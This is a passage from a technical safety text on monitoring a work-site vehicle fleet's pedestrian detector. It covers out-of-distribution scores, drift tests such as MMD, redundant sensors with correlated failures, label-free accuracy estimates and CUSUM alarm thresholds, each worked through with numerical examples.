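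Dario and colleagues detect unfamiliar images without a neural network. They measure each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. Their monitor flags an image if any of the four is more extreme than a limit set from the training data. If each limit excludes 1% of familiar images, the four together flag up to 4% of them, but engineers can see which property caused an alarm. Dario and colleagues point out that when an alarm comes from a score inside the model, nobody can tell whether the image was odd or the model misread an ordinary one.

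All of these scores work poorly for small people in large scenes. Someone 15 metres from the fleet's camera fills about 0.6% of the image, so unusual clothing hardly changes a score for the whole frame. Scoring only the boxes around detected people solves that problem, but a person the detector misses has no box and therefore gets no score. The fleet could instead score a crop of the image wherever the laser scanner detects something the size of a person, but the scanner's range is short, so the crop may come too late for normal braking.

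### Learned confidence and its threshold

Networks often give high softmax values even to nonsense inputs. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, therefore trained a network to produce a separate confidence value c, between 0 and 1, alongside its class probabilities p. They compare the training to an exam in which a student can ask for hints but loses marks for each one. The network gets a hint when the training procedure mixes the true answer y into its prediction:

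p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

The training loss then has two parts, where p′ is the adjusted probability of the true class:

L = −log(p′) − λ · log(c)

A low c brings the prediction closer to the truth, which shrinks the first part of the loss but enlarges the second. The weight λ sets how heavily the loss penalises a hint. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of only 0.2, and λ is 0.5. With c = 1 there is no hint, and the loss is 1.61. With c = 0.42 the adjusted probability is 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.84. If the network had given the true class 0.95, any hint would raise the loss. Training therefore lowers c on images like those the network gets wrong. In operation there is no true answer to mix in, and the monitor flags an image whenever c is below a threshold.

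The formula also shows why the threshold does not carry over to a new model. For a single training image, the loss is smallest at

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p))

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Here p is the original probability of the true class. With p = 0.2, the best c is 0.42 if λ is 0.5 and 0.63 if λ is 1. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the image in one case and pass it in the other, although the network's answer is equally poor in both. Nor does λ stay fixed. DeVries and Taylor found that c often drifted towards 1 for every image, so they set a target for the average of −log(c) and adjust λ after each training step to hold it there. Two releases trained on different data can therefore end up with different scales.

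For this reason Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the confidence value is not a probability and cannot be compared between models. A safety case should therefore let the threshold vary between models rather than fix it at a value such as 0.7. It can limit the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong with confidence above the threshold, and set a minimum for the share on which it is right with confidence above it. Without the minimum, a monitor that rejected every input would pass. Each release then uses a threshold that meets both requirements.

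Resetting the threshold would be easy with a large collection of unfamiliar images, but few projects have one. DeVries and Taylor substituted the model's own errors on held-out familiar images. On a set of small everyday photographs, using this substitute raised the average of the two error rates (familiar images flagged and unfamiliar images passed) only from 9–11% to 11–13%. This would be harder for the fleet because its detector missed only 6 of 3,000 encounters, which leaves few errors to use.

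### Comparing a week of images with the validation

To check a stream of inputs, engineers test whether the validation features and the live features could have come from the same distribution. A common measure of the difference between the two samples is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar features are within each sample with how similar they are across the samples.

Take one feature that rises as clothing gets darker. Four validation images have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four live images have 5, 6, 7 and 8. The similarity of two values a and b is

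k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/2)

which is 1 for equal values, 0.61 for values one apart and 0.14 for values two apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the validation sample, plus the average within the live sample, minus twice the average between them. (The averages within a sample include each value's similarity to itself.)

MMD² = 0.513 + 0.513 − 2 × 0.057 ≈ 0.91

Engineers use a permutation test to find out whether 0.91 is large. If nothing has changed, the labels "validation" and "live" are arbitrary, and every division of the eight values into two labelled groups of four was equally likely. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the observed one and the same one with its labels swapped give a distance as large as 0.91, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The test therefore detects a change at the usual 5% level.

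| Validation values | Live values | MMD² | Divisions with at least this distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.91 | 2 of 70 | 0.029 |
| 1, 3, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 0.16 | 64 of 70 | 0.91 |

Real tests use hundreds of features and thousands of images, and they try a random selection of divisions because there are too many to try them all. This takes a lot of computation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes a version that needs less. It compares the data in batches without shuffling, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of batches rather than to the square of that number.

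The permutation test also assumes independent images, so the fleet should use one image per encounter. Otherwise 50 frames of the same worker may look like a change in the inputs.

The samples should also come from the same cameras. *Cross-Camera Cow Identification via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026) applied MMD to raw pixels from cameras on a farm and found a highly significant difference between every pair of cameras. If the fleet compared validation images from three vehicles with live images from all 50, the test would probably raise an alarm in the first week. Comparing network features instead of pixels may remove some of these differences, but it can also remove the change that the test is meant to detect. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the results of two-sample tests can depend on the features.

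With enough images, even a trivial difference produces a tiny p-value, so a reviewer also needs to know how big the change is. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to tell whether a driving record comes from the old or the new data. If the two are alike, it will be right about half the time. The distance between the two distributions is twice the amount by which the best possible classifier's accuracy exceeds 50%. This is the same measure that gave 0.3 for the fleet's December mix of day and night. Guessing "December" for every night image and "validation" for every day image would be right 65% of the time, which exceeds 50% by 0.15, and doubling that gives 0.3.

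A trained classifier gives only a lower estimate of the distance between two sets of data, because a better classifier might find more differences. In one of the synthetic tests by Lu and colleagues, where the difference was confined to part of the data, accuracy was 53.1% and the p-value was 0.012. The change was clearly detectable, but the estimated distance was only about 0.06. Their method then searches for groups of similar records that the classifier assigns mostly to one side. For the fleet, an engineer could use these groups to find the pictures of dark blue overalls.

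### Detection and false-alarm rates

Researchers usually score these monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. They often add the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. (Some, including DeVries and Taylor, count familiar inputs as the positives, which reverses the meaning of that figure, so a reviewer should check.)

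Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried both tasks on aerial photographs like those a drone might take. They trained classifiers on one public collection and tested them on others that had the same classes but came from different places and cameras. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) separated driving images taken in normal conditions from those with poor visibility, changed lighting or bad weather.

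In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) monitored software that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. They shifted recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction error. *Lost in Fog* (2026) added disturbances such as noise to the input images of a driving model that explains its plan in words, and raised an alarm when the explanation changed.

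| Work | What the monitor uses | Shift tested | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almansour and Tonguz | Six scores for single aerial images | Other places and cameras | 0.71–0.77 | 83–88% at 95% detection |
| *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* | Features of single driving images | Visibility, light and weather | 0.83 | Not stated |
| Guo and Su | Accumulated prediction errors | Small artificial changes to vehicle paths | 0.84–0.93 | 24–39% at 95% detection |
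| *Lost in Fog* | Changes in the model's explanation | Mild image noise | 0.87 | 4% at 79% detection |

The aerial result is poor for single images. A threshold that catches 95% of the foreign photographs also flags more than 80% of familiar ones, so a vehicle that slowed at every flag would hardly ever drive at normal speed. The two best results depend on information that the fleet does not have. Guo and Su use the true paths of other vehicles, which become visible a moment later, but a pedestrian detector gets no such later evidence that it has missed someone. In *Lost in Fog*, the alarm compares each noisy image with a clean copy, and no clean copy exists in operation. The "unsafe events" it caught were planned paths more than 5 metres off.

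Monitors detect shifts better when they can collect evidence from several inputs. Almansour and Tonguz also ran statistical tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images, and detection generally rose with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test had consistently high detection rates with only 16 images for one combination of model and image collection. Other tests needed more images, and the ranking of the tests varied with the model and the shift. The study measured detection only on windows that contained a shift, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. The fleet collects 64 encounters in about nine minutes, but a single vehicle takes nearly eight hours, which is too long to help it respond to the person in unusual clothing.

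More data does not always make a shift reliably detectable. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated an older benchmark of stream tests on small images. The easiest kind of shift to detect was one in which the images and the mix of classes changed together. With 1,000 samples, the tests detected this shift 100% of the time on handwritten digits but only about 60% of the time on everyday photographs.

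False alarms also tend to cluster in particular places. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), two older methods labelled tree trunks in forest scenes as unknown objects. A site vehicle with that fault would slow at the same row of trees every day, and the operator would soon want to switch the monitor off.

### What an alarm proves

An alarm shows at most that the input differs from the reference. The learned sensor may still handle it well. In the aerial tests by Almansour and Tonguz, the smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the foreign collections. That is a serious loss, but a perfect out-of-distribution detector would have flagged every image in that collection, including the 84% that the classifier got right. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings.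 Black ceilings can make its network very uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task.

The absence of an alarm from the monitor proves even less. The fleet's detector missed 6 people in validation, and validation images are familiar by definition, so even a perfect monitor of unfamiliar images would have caught none of those misses. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) makes the same point about training data, which often contain examples that the finished model still gets wrong.

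Suppose 2% of the fleet's 10,000 daily encounters with people are unfamiliar, and the detector misses 2% of people in those and 0.2% in the rest. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar encounter and no others raises 200 alarms a day. The detector reports the person in 196 of those encounters and misses the person in 4. It also misses about 20 people in familiar encounters, where the monitor raises no alarm. A miss is therefore ten times as likely when there is an alarm as when there is none, but the monitor catches only about one miss in six.

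In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested monitors on popular image datasets. They found that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor with the best score was not necessarily the best at catching errors. They recommend judging monitors by how well they reject wrong predictions, which seems right for any monitor meant to stop the vehicle from acting on a mistake.

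Stream alarms have a similar weakness. New gravel on the site roads may change every image without affecting any detections. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that conditions that look quite different can affect a detector in similar ways, and that a fixed confidence threshold can give a different recall when images are blurred, noisy or foggy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses "harmful" only for shifts that degrade performance excessively, and detecting them requires an estimate of the actual error.

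Input monitoring cannot detect pure concept shift, because the input distribution p(x) stays the same. The fleet therefore relies on the site's change notices to learn whether assumption A6, which concerns the meaning of "pedestrian", still holds.

### Why a safety case should still include them

Hodge and colleagues accept most of these objections. They criticise treating "unfamiliar" as "unsafe", and they note that a model's accuracy is not its level of safety. They still expect out-of-distribution detection to be a vital part of protecting an autonomous system. A safety case covers only the intended operating conditions, so nobody can guarantee safety outside them, even if the system happens to work safely there. An alarm is therefore an undercutting defeater for the claim about the miss rate, meaning that it removes support for the claim without showing that the claim is false.

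These monitors are also practical because they need no ground truth, so they can react before anybody has labelled an image. They can detect both sudden and gradual changes. Hodge and colleagues mention a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot has to notice at once, and the slow growth of plants around an agricultural robot. Flagged images also show engineers where they have too little data. If engineers can label 500 images a week, some of them should be flagged images and the rest should be chosen at random, so that familiar failures also turn up.

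The monitor needs its own requirements. Hodge and colleagues want these to specify a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, rather than just call for "a robust OOD detector". They advise against relying on AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds, because in a safety-critical system a missed unfamiliar input matters more than a good average. Too many false alarms also do harm, because they slow the system and operators stop trusting it. Worst-case running time matters most when a vehicle has to brake, but few of the papers they reviewed report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

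For the fleet, each kind of monitor could support a narrow claim:

| Monitor | Claim it could support | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score for single images | The vehicle slows for at least 90% of people in the unusual clothing tested | Site trials that include people whom the detector misses |
| Learned confidence | Release 3 is wrong with high confidence on no more than 0.1% of images | Labelled test images, and a threshold set for release 3 |
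| Comparison of streams | This month's images do not differ from the validation by more than a stated amount | Trials with known changes of several sizes |

The amount stated in the last row can be uncomfortably large. The engineers could find it by replacing 5%, 10% and 20% of an ordinary week's images with pictures of people in dark blue and running the test on each mixture. Suppose the test detects the change at 20% but not at 10%, and the detector misses 5% of people in dark blue and 0.2% of everybody else. If people in dark blue made up 10% of the mixture, the overall miss rate would rise to 0.68%, above the fleet's limit of 0.5%, without the test raising an alarm.

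## Detecting lost accuracy when the right answer is unknown

A monitor that compares images cannot count the detector's errors, because that requires the right answers, which nobody supplies while a vehicle is working. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated vehicle at a crosswalk. Its safety engineers may want to monitor the probability of missing a pedestrian, but the vehicle cannot measure this directly, so they have to use substitutes. Substitutes that use information from outside the detector are generally stronger.

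### Labelling a random sample by hand

The strongest check is an audit, in which people watch randomly chosen recordings, mark every pedestrian and compare their marks with the detector's output. An audit doesn't depend on a theory of how the detector fails, so it can find failures nobody expected. It can even detect concept shift. For example, if the site starts to count scooter riders as pedestrians and the labellers follow the new rule, the measured miss rate will rise.

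If a vehicle logs an encounter only when its detector reports a person, sampling the log cannot reveal the people the detector missed. The engineers therefore have to sample driving time rather than logged encounters. Each vehicle has an encounter about every seven minutes, so 3,000 encounters take about 360 hours of recordings.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports that labelling a single frame takes from five minutes for simple boxes to 90 minutes for a full outline of everything in it. At German wages in 2019, that cost between about €0.77 and €22.50. Labelling 3,000 encounters at five minutes each would take 250 hours, plus the time spent finding them. The results may arrive weeks after the driving, and smaller changes in accuracy take many more encounters to detect.

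Labellers can also make the same mistakes as the detector. Someone working from a dark image may overlook the same person in dark clothing that the detector missed, and nobody can label a person hidden behind mud on the lens. If labellers overlook a fifth of the people the detector missed, a true miss rate of 0.5% would be estimated as about 0.4%. A thermal camera on a few of the vehicles, used only for the audit, would reduce this error.

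### Later views and mapped objects

A vehicle often gets a better view of a person as it approaches. If a vehicle travelling at 15 km/h (4.2 metres a second) first detects a standing worker at 8 metres, software can go back 1.7 seconds in the recording, to when the worker was 15 metres away, and check whether the worker was already in view. This check finds detections that came too late for normal braking. It cannot find people whom the detector misses in every frame or who walk away before the vehicle gets close.

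Later observations can also show what an object is. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that when a system cannot tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, it should keep both possibilities open until further observations identify the object or it has to take a safe action such as braking. Once the object is identified, engineers can label the earlier frames. This mainly requires storage and computing time, since most cases need no human labeller.

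Maps provide right answers for objects that don't move. If surveyors record the positions of 20 posts and a vehicle passes each one ten times a day, the detector gets 200 tests a day with known answers, provided it has a class for posts. A fall in recall from 99% to 95% would raise the expected number of misses from 2 to 10 a day. Such a fall can reveal haze, misalignment or a faulty software update within a day or so. Posts provide little evidence of how clothing or posture affects detection, and the map needs an update whenever somebody moves a post. The site could extend the method by putting mannequins in dark blue overalls at surveyed positions, although a detector may miss a walking person more or less often than a mannequin.

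### Comparing sensors and models

A second detector can use a different sensor, or a different model on the same images. Software then records every case in which only one of the two detectors reports a person. These disagreements can reveal misses by either detector, but somebody still has to decide which was right. This method also requires more computing power and perhaps another sensor on every vehicle.

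Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Because the labels give the right answers, the results show what share of the camera detector's misses a comparison of the two detectors would have revealed. The last column below gives that share.

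| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Camera misses found by lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 36% |
| All within 10 metres | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 72% |

(These miss rates are far higher than the fleet's, partly because the data include distant objects and a badly placed box counts as a miss.)

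The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%. If these misses were independent, about 29% of pedestrians would have been missed by both detectors, but 37.1% were. Within 10 metres, both missed 5.2% of all objects, compared with the 2.9% expected under independence. Distance probably explains part of the pedestrian result, since faraway people appear small and are hard for either sensor to detect. Whatever the cause, comparing the two detectors reveals fewer misses when they tend to miss the same objects.

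Combining the two outputs by a vote has limits too. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, point out that no voting rule can correct an error that all the detectors make. They show that the reliability of any vote lies between the share of cases that every detector gets right and the share that at least one gets right. For recall alone, these bounds are 28.4% and 62.9% for pedestrians in the nuScenes results.

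Different sensors can share other weaknesses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object that both radar and lidar fail to report because their algorithms have trouble separating it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. Comparing two models that share training data and design is an even weaker check. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) warns that such models may make the same mistakes when conditions change, so counting their disagreements can underestimate the error rate.

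Gottschalk and colleagues measured this effect on pairs of small image classifiers. When both classifiers learned from the same images, the correlation between their failures was 0.71 to 0.74. With separate training images it fell only to between 0.57 and 0.66, and changing the network design made little difference. The tasks were handwritten letters and small photographs, so the numbers may not carry over to pedestrians. For two detectors that each fail with a small probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is roughly

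p(both fail) ≈ ρ · p + p²

Suppose the fleet adds a second detector that also misses 0.2% of encounters. If the two detectors failed independently, both would miss the same person about once in 25 days. If their failures had a correlation of 0.6, both would miss about 12 people a day, and comparing their outputs would reveal only about 8 of the first detector's 20 daily misses.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving that the correlation is low takes about as much labelled data as testing the whole system directly. A second detector therefore does not remove the need for labels.

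### How a shared gap weakens a majority vote

Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, has a recall of 0.991. The majority is right when three, four or five sensors are right:

10 · 0.9³ · 0.1² + 5 · 0.9⁴ · 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.9914

(They give the same figure for precision, but that holds only if a person is present in half of the cases.)

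Now suppose that all five training sets lack people who crouch, and that all five sensors therefore miss everybody who does. Let s be the share of people who crouch. Each sensor still detects 90% of people overall, so it misses a share q of the others, where

s + (1 − s) · q = 0.1

If the sensors' remaining misses are independent, the results are:

| People in the shared gap (s) | Majority right | Majority wrong | Share of the vote's gain lost |
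|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 2% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 5% | 94.9% | 5.1% | 47% |
| 8% | 92.0% | 8.0% | 78% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 100% |

A gap that affects one person in 20 removes almost half of the improvement over a single sensor and makes the majority wrong six times as often as it would be if the sensors' errors were independent. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this, because each one is still 90% accurate.

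The gap does even more harm when the comparison is used as a monitor. Five independent sensors would all miss the same person only once in 100,000 cases. With a 5% gap, all five miss the same person once in 20 cases, and the comparison raises no alarm because they agree. Bloomfield and colleagues expect rain to do less harm here, since it may cause different errors in different sensors, which a comparison can detect.

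Assuming independence also lets us estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silence Is Not Assurance* for lane keeping assistance in 13 production car models. For each second of driving, they recorded whether the dashboard reported the lane as detected, whether a separate camera system had low confidence in the lane markings, and whether the driver steered hard soon afterwards. They then fitted a statistical model to find the share of seconds with hard-to-detect markings, and the error rates of the three signals, that best explained how often each combination of signals occurred. They estimated that the dashboard reported a lost lane in only 47% of the seconds with hard-to-detect markings.

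Three yes-or-no signals have eight possible combinations, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the share of degraded seconds and two error rates for each signal. Estimating them uses all seven numbers, which leaves none to test the assumption that the errors are independent. If two signals often fail together, their agreement may be counted as correct in the model. Yang and colleagues also found, by direct count, that the dashboard reported a lost lane in 45% of the seconds in which the separate camera system had low confidence. This is reassuringly close to 47%, but the count uses the camera system as the reference, so it cannot show whether the two fail together.

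### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aslam, Habib and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology built a function monitor into a Volkswagen ID.3 (*Connected Dependability Cage*, 2026). The monitor compares the lists of objects that different perception models produce, but only within a safe zone around the car, so that harmless mismatches over distant objects do not keep raising alarms. The zone's size and shape depend on the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. Inside the zone, the monitor compares each object's class, distance and box size. It raises a flag if the differences exceed limits taken from the hazard analysis, and the design then excludes the outvoted model's output.

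A separate anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and related methods to detect objects or behaviour unlike the training data. Its alarm is meant to switch the car to a simpler backup that has no learned model and instead groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by size and shape. Either monitor also starts a recording that engineers can use for retraining.

The researchers tested each monitor in one staged scene in a car park. In the first scene, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera model detected a truck, while the lidar model detected no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor flagged the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop.

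In the second scene, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, it recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised a flag.

Both monitors worked in their scenes, but two scenes are too few to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and say they have not yet tested the switch to the backup. The second run repeated a scene from the retraining data, so it provides little evidence about people lying on other roads. Neither scene tested the case in which both models miss a person.

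When two models disagree, there is no majority, so the test car could only stop. With three models, a majority rule would discard a real pedestrian whom only one of them detected. The vehicle should therefore slow down whenever the models disagree about a pedestrian, even if most of them detect no one.

### Continuity between frames

*Failing to Learn* (2017) finds missed objects by using the fact that people do not vanish from one frame to the next. A tracker uses the detections from earlier frames to predict where each object should be now, and a missing detection at that position suggests an error. The method also compares the left and right images of a stereo camera, using the known shift between them to transfer detections from one to the other.

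These checks are easy to add, since a vehicle usually has a tracker already. They find detections that flicker, but not a person whom the detector misses in every frame or in both stereo images. A frozen camera also passes the continuity check, because the same people stay in the same places. The checks raise false alarms when somebody steps behind a truck.

Track continuity is more useful for showing a trend than for proving a particular miss. If gaps within tracks rise from 2% of frames to 4%, the detector has probably become weaker, even if it still reports everyone in time. The gap rate is probably lower than the true miss rate per frame, because it excludes people without a track.

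### Stability under small changes

The health monitor that makes small changes to an image uses a score called attribution-based confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues explain how to calculate it. An attribution method first divides the model's score among the input features, so that Aⱼ is the contribution of feature j and the contributions add up to the score. The engineers also choose a baseline input, such as a black image. Software then makes many altered copies of the original input, and in each copy it resets feature j to its baseline value with probability

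P(j) = |Aⱼ / xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ / xₖ|

where xⱼ is the feature's original value. The confidence is the share of copies that get the same answer as the original.

Suppose a model reports a pedestrian when the score is above 2.5, and an image scores 5 from three features, each with the value 1. An orange jacket contributes 3, and the head and legs contribute 1 each. The software resets the jacket in 60% of the copies, which leaves a score of at most 2, so the answer changes. In the other 40%, the score is at least 3 and the answer stays the same, so the confidence is 0.4. If the three features contributed equally, the answer would stay the same whenever at least two of them remained, and the confidence would be 0.74. The original score is 5 in both cases, but the first model depends heavily on the jacket and may miss a person wearing another colour.

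The method treats the model as a black box, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that it needs no recalibration after retraining. It takes a lot of computation in operation, because using 100 copies means running the model 100 extra times for each image. It also cannot detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer for every copy.

Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that the method works well when an unfamiliar input gets the same answer as the baseline. This happens when the model misses a pedestrian, because it reports nobody in that image and should also report nobody in the black baseline image. Moving the image closer to black will usually leave the answer unchanged, so the miss gets a high confidence. For the fleet, the method is better suited to checking reported pedestrians than to checking an apparently empty road.

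### Estimating the error rate from confidence

The easiest substitute uses only the confidence values that the model already produces. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence over a day estimates its accuracy that day. Engineers can instead use a confidence threshold. If the model got 2% of the validation images wrong, they set the threshold so that 2% of all the validation images fall below it. If 5% of this week's images fall below it, they estimate an error rate of 5%.

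Either method can detect a general rise in uncertainty within hours, without labels or extra hardware. However, calibration can fail when conditions change. Zang and colleagues explain that detectors tend to become overconfident on unfamiliar data, so their average confidence overstates their accuracy. Their alternative compares the detector's output probabilities with the mix of classes in the training data. In experiments on measured radar data, it gave better accuracy estimates than the usual methods. It would be risky for the fleet, though, because the actual mix of classes can change. If the site closes a footpath and fewer people appear, the method could wrongly indicate lost accuracy.

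Unlabelled data alone cannot determine accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) states that every estimate needs an assumption linking confidence in validation to correctness in use, and describes its own method as a monitoring tool that cannot ensure safety under every kind of change. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common assumption is that p(y|x) stays the same, which rules out concept shift. The fleet's December estimate, recalculated for more night encounters, depends on a similar assumption.

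Missed people cause a further problem for object detectors. The radar detectors that Zang and colleagues studied classify every cell of the signal, so a missed target still has a confidence value. A camera detector usually attaches confidence only to the boxes it reports, so averaging those values gives some information about false alarms but almost none about misses. Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) combined four lidar models, but every combined detection started from a box produced by the first. A car that the first model missed therefore got no score, even if the other three detected it.

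### Why labelling only disagreements gives the wrong rate

Labelling is expensive, so developers may label only the suspicious cases. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data flywheel" in which a fleet flags suspected mistakes, people relabel them, and developers retrain the model on the results. This is a sensible way to collect training data, but the flagged cases alone cannot show how often the detector fails.

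Suppose the fleet has 70,000 encounters in a week and the detector misses 420 people, or 0.6%, above the 0.5% limit. A second model disagrees with the detector in 1,000 encounters. Labellers find that 168 of these are real misses and that the second model is wrong in the other 832. The remaining 252 misses produce no disagreement.

Dividing 168 by the 1,000 labelled encounters gives a miss rate of 16.8%, which is far too high, while dividing by all 70,000 gives 0.24%, which looks safe but is too low. Counting incidents can underestimate the rate even more. If only 30 of the misses led to an emergency stop by the laser scanner, the incident log would give a miss rate of 0.04%.

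A random sample of the other driving time corrects the estimate. Suppose the engineers choose 1 in 23 of the remaining recordings at random, which comes to about 365 hours, and have people mark every pedestrian. They can expect to find about 3,000 encounters with 11 misses. Each of these misses stands for 23, because the recording that contains it had a 1 in 23 chance of selection. The engineers labelled every disagreement, so each miss found there counts once:

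(168 + 23 × 11) / 70,000 = 0.60%

The estimate is right on average but not precise. With 11 misses in the random part, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 0.9%, so this one week of data is not enough to prove that the fleet had exceeded its limit.

The random sample also lets the engineers estimate what share of misses the comparison catches, which here is 168 of about 421, or 40%. That share can fall if the contractor's dark blue overalls cause both models to miss the same people. Disagreements may then become rarer while the miss rate rises, and without auditing the random sample, the engineers could mistake the drop in disagreements for an improvement.

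## Choosing alarm thresholds and counting the harm before an alarm

Suppose the fleet's engineers audit 100 randomly chosen encounters a day. At the normal miss rate of 0.2%, about four days in five show no misses. If the rate rises to 1%, more than a third of days still show none. One day's audit therefore cannot reliably distinguish the two rates, and the engineers must decide how much evidence to collect before raising an alarm. If they wait longer, the sensors miss more pedestrians before the alarm, but if they act on too little evidence, they raise more false alarms.

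### Why a daily significance test fails

A significance test at the 5% level raises an alarm when a result at least as bad as the one observed would have less than a 5% chance if nothing had changed. For 100 encounters at a normal miss rate of 0.2%, two misses are enough to raise the alarm, because the chance of two or more is only 1.7%. That chance of a false alarm is acceptable for a single test, but a test repeated every day on 100 new encounters would raise a false alarm about every 57 days on average, and at least one in almost every year.

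Testing all the data collected so far, instead of one day's, has the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes-or-no data with a known average and calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon exceeded 10%.

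The engineers could divide one error budget among all the days. One schedule that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried gives day i a share of 6/(π²i²). With a total budget of 5%, day 30 gets about 0.003%, so an alarm that day would require five misses in 100 encounters. Even at a true miss rate of 1%, this happens only about once in 290 days.

### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one day to the next. Each encounter gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is at the rate to be caught (1%) and at the normal rate (0.2%):

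miss: ln(0.01 / 0.002) = +1.61

detection: ln(0.99 / 0.998) = −0.008

*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same scores for monitoring surgeons, with a bad outcome in place of a miss. The test adds each new score ℓₙ to a running sum W, which never goes below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

Here is one possible path with a threshold of 5:

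| Event | Running sum |
|---|---|
| First miss | 1.61 |
| 60 detections, then a miss | 2.74 |
| 90 detections, then a miss | 3.62 |
| 50 detections, then a miss | 4.83 |
| 120 detections, then a miss | 5.47 (alarm) |

About 200 detections cancel one miss. Resetting the sum at zero prevents a good year from delaying a later alarm. Without the reset, the sum would fall to about −176 after 36,500 audited encounters at the normal miss rate, and at a miss rate of 1% it would then take about 216 days to climb back to zero.

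A simpler rule would be to count each day's misses separately and raise an alarm at three. It would give a false alarm only about once every 890 days, but would take about 13 days to detect a miss rate of 1%. The rule ignores past observations, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call "information loss" in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*.

Hospitals have used CUSUM on outcomes about as rare as the fleet's misses. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes its use on records of newborns with low scores on the Apgar test, a quick rating of a baby's condition. The baseline rate was 0.44%. Over a year there were 27 cases, ten more than expected, and the chart signalled. According to the study, a signal shows that the rate has changed but not why, and any investigation should start by checking the data. For the fleet, that means checking the labels before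 looking for a fault in the camera.

### The two average run lengths

Two averages describe a CUSUM. One is the number of encounters from a change to the alarm, and the other is the number between false alarms when nothing has changed. At a miss rate of 1%, the sum gains an average of 0.0081 per encounter:

0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.00805 = 0.0081

At 0.2%, the same calculation gives an average loss of 0.0048. The standard approximations are then

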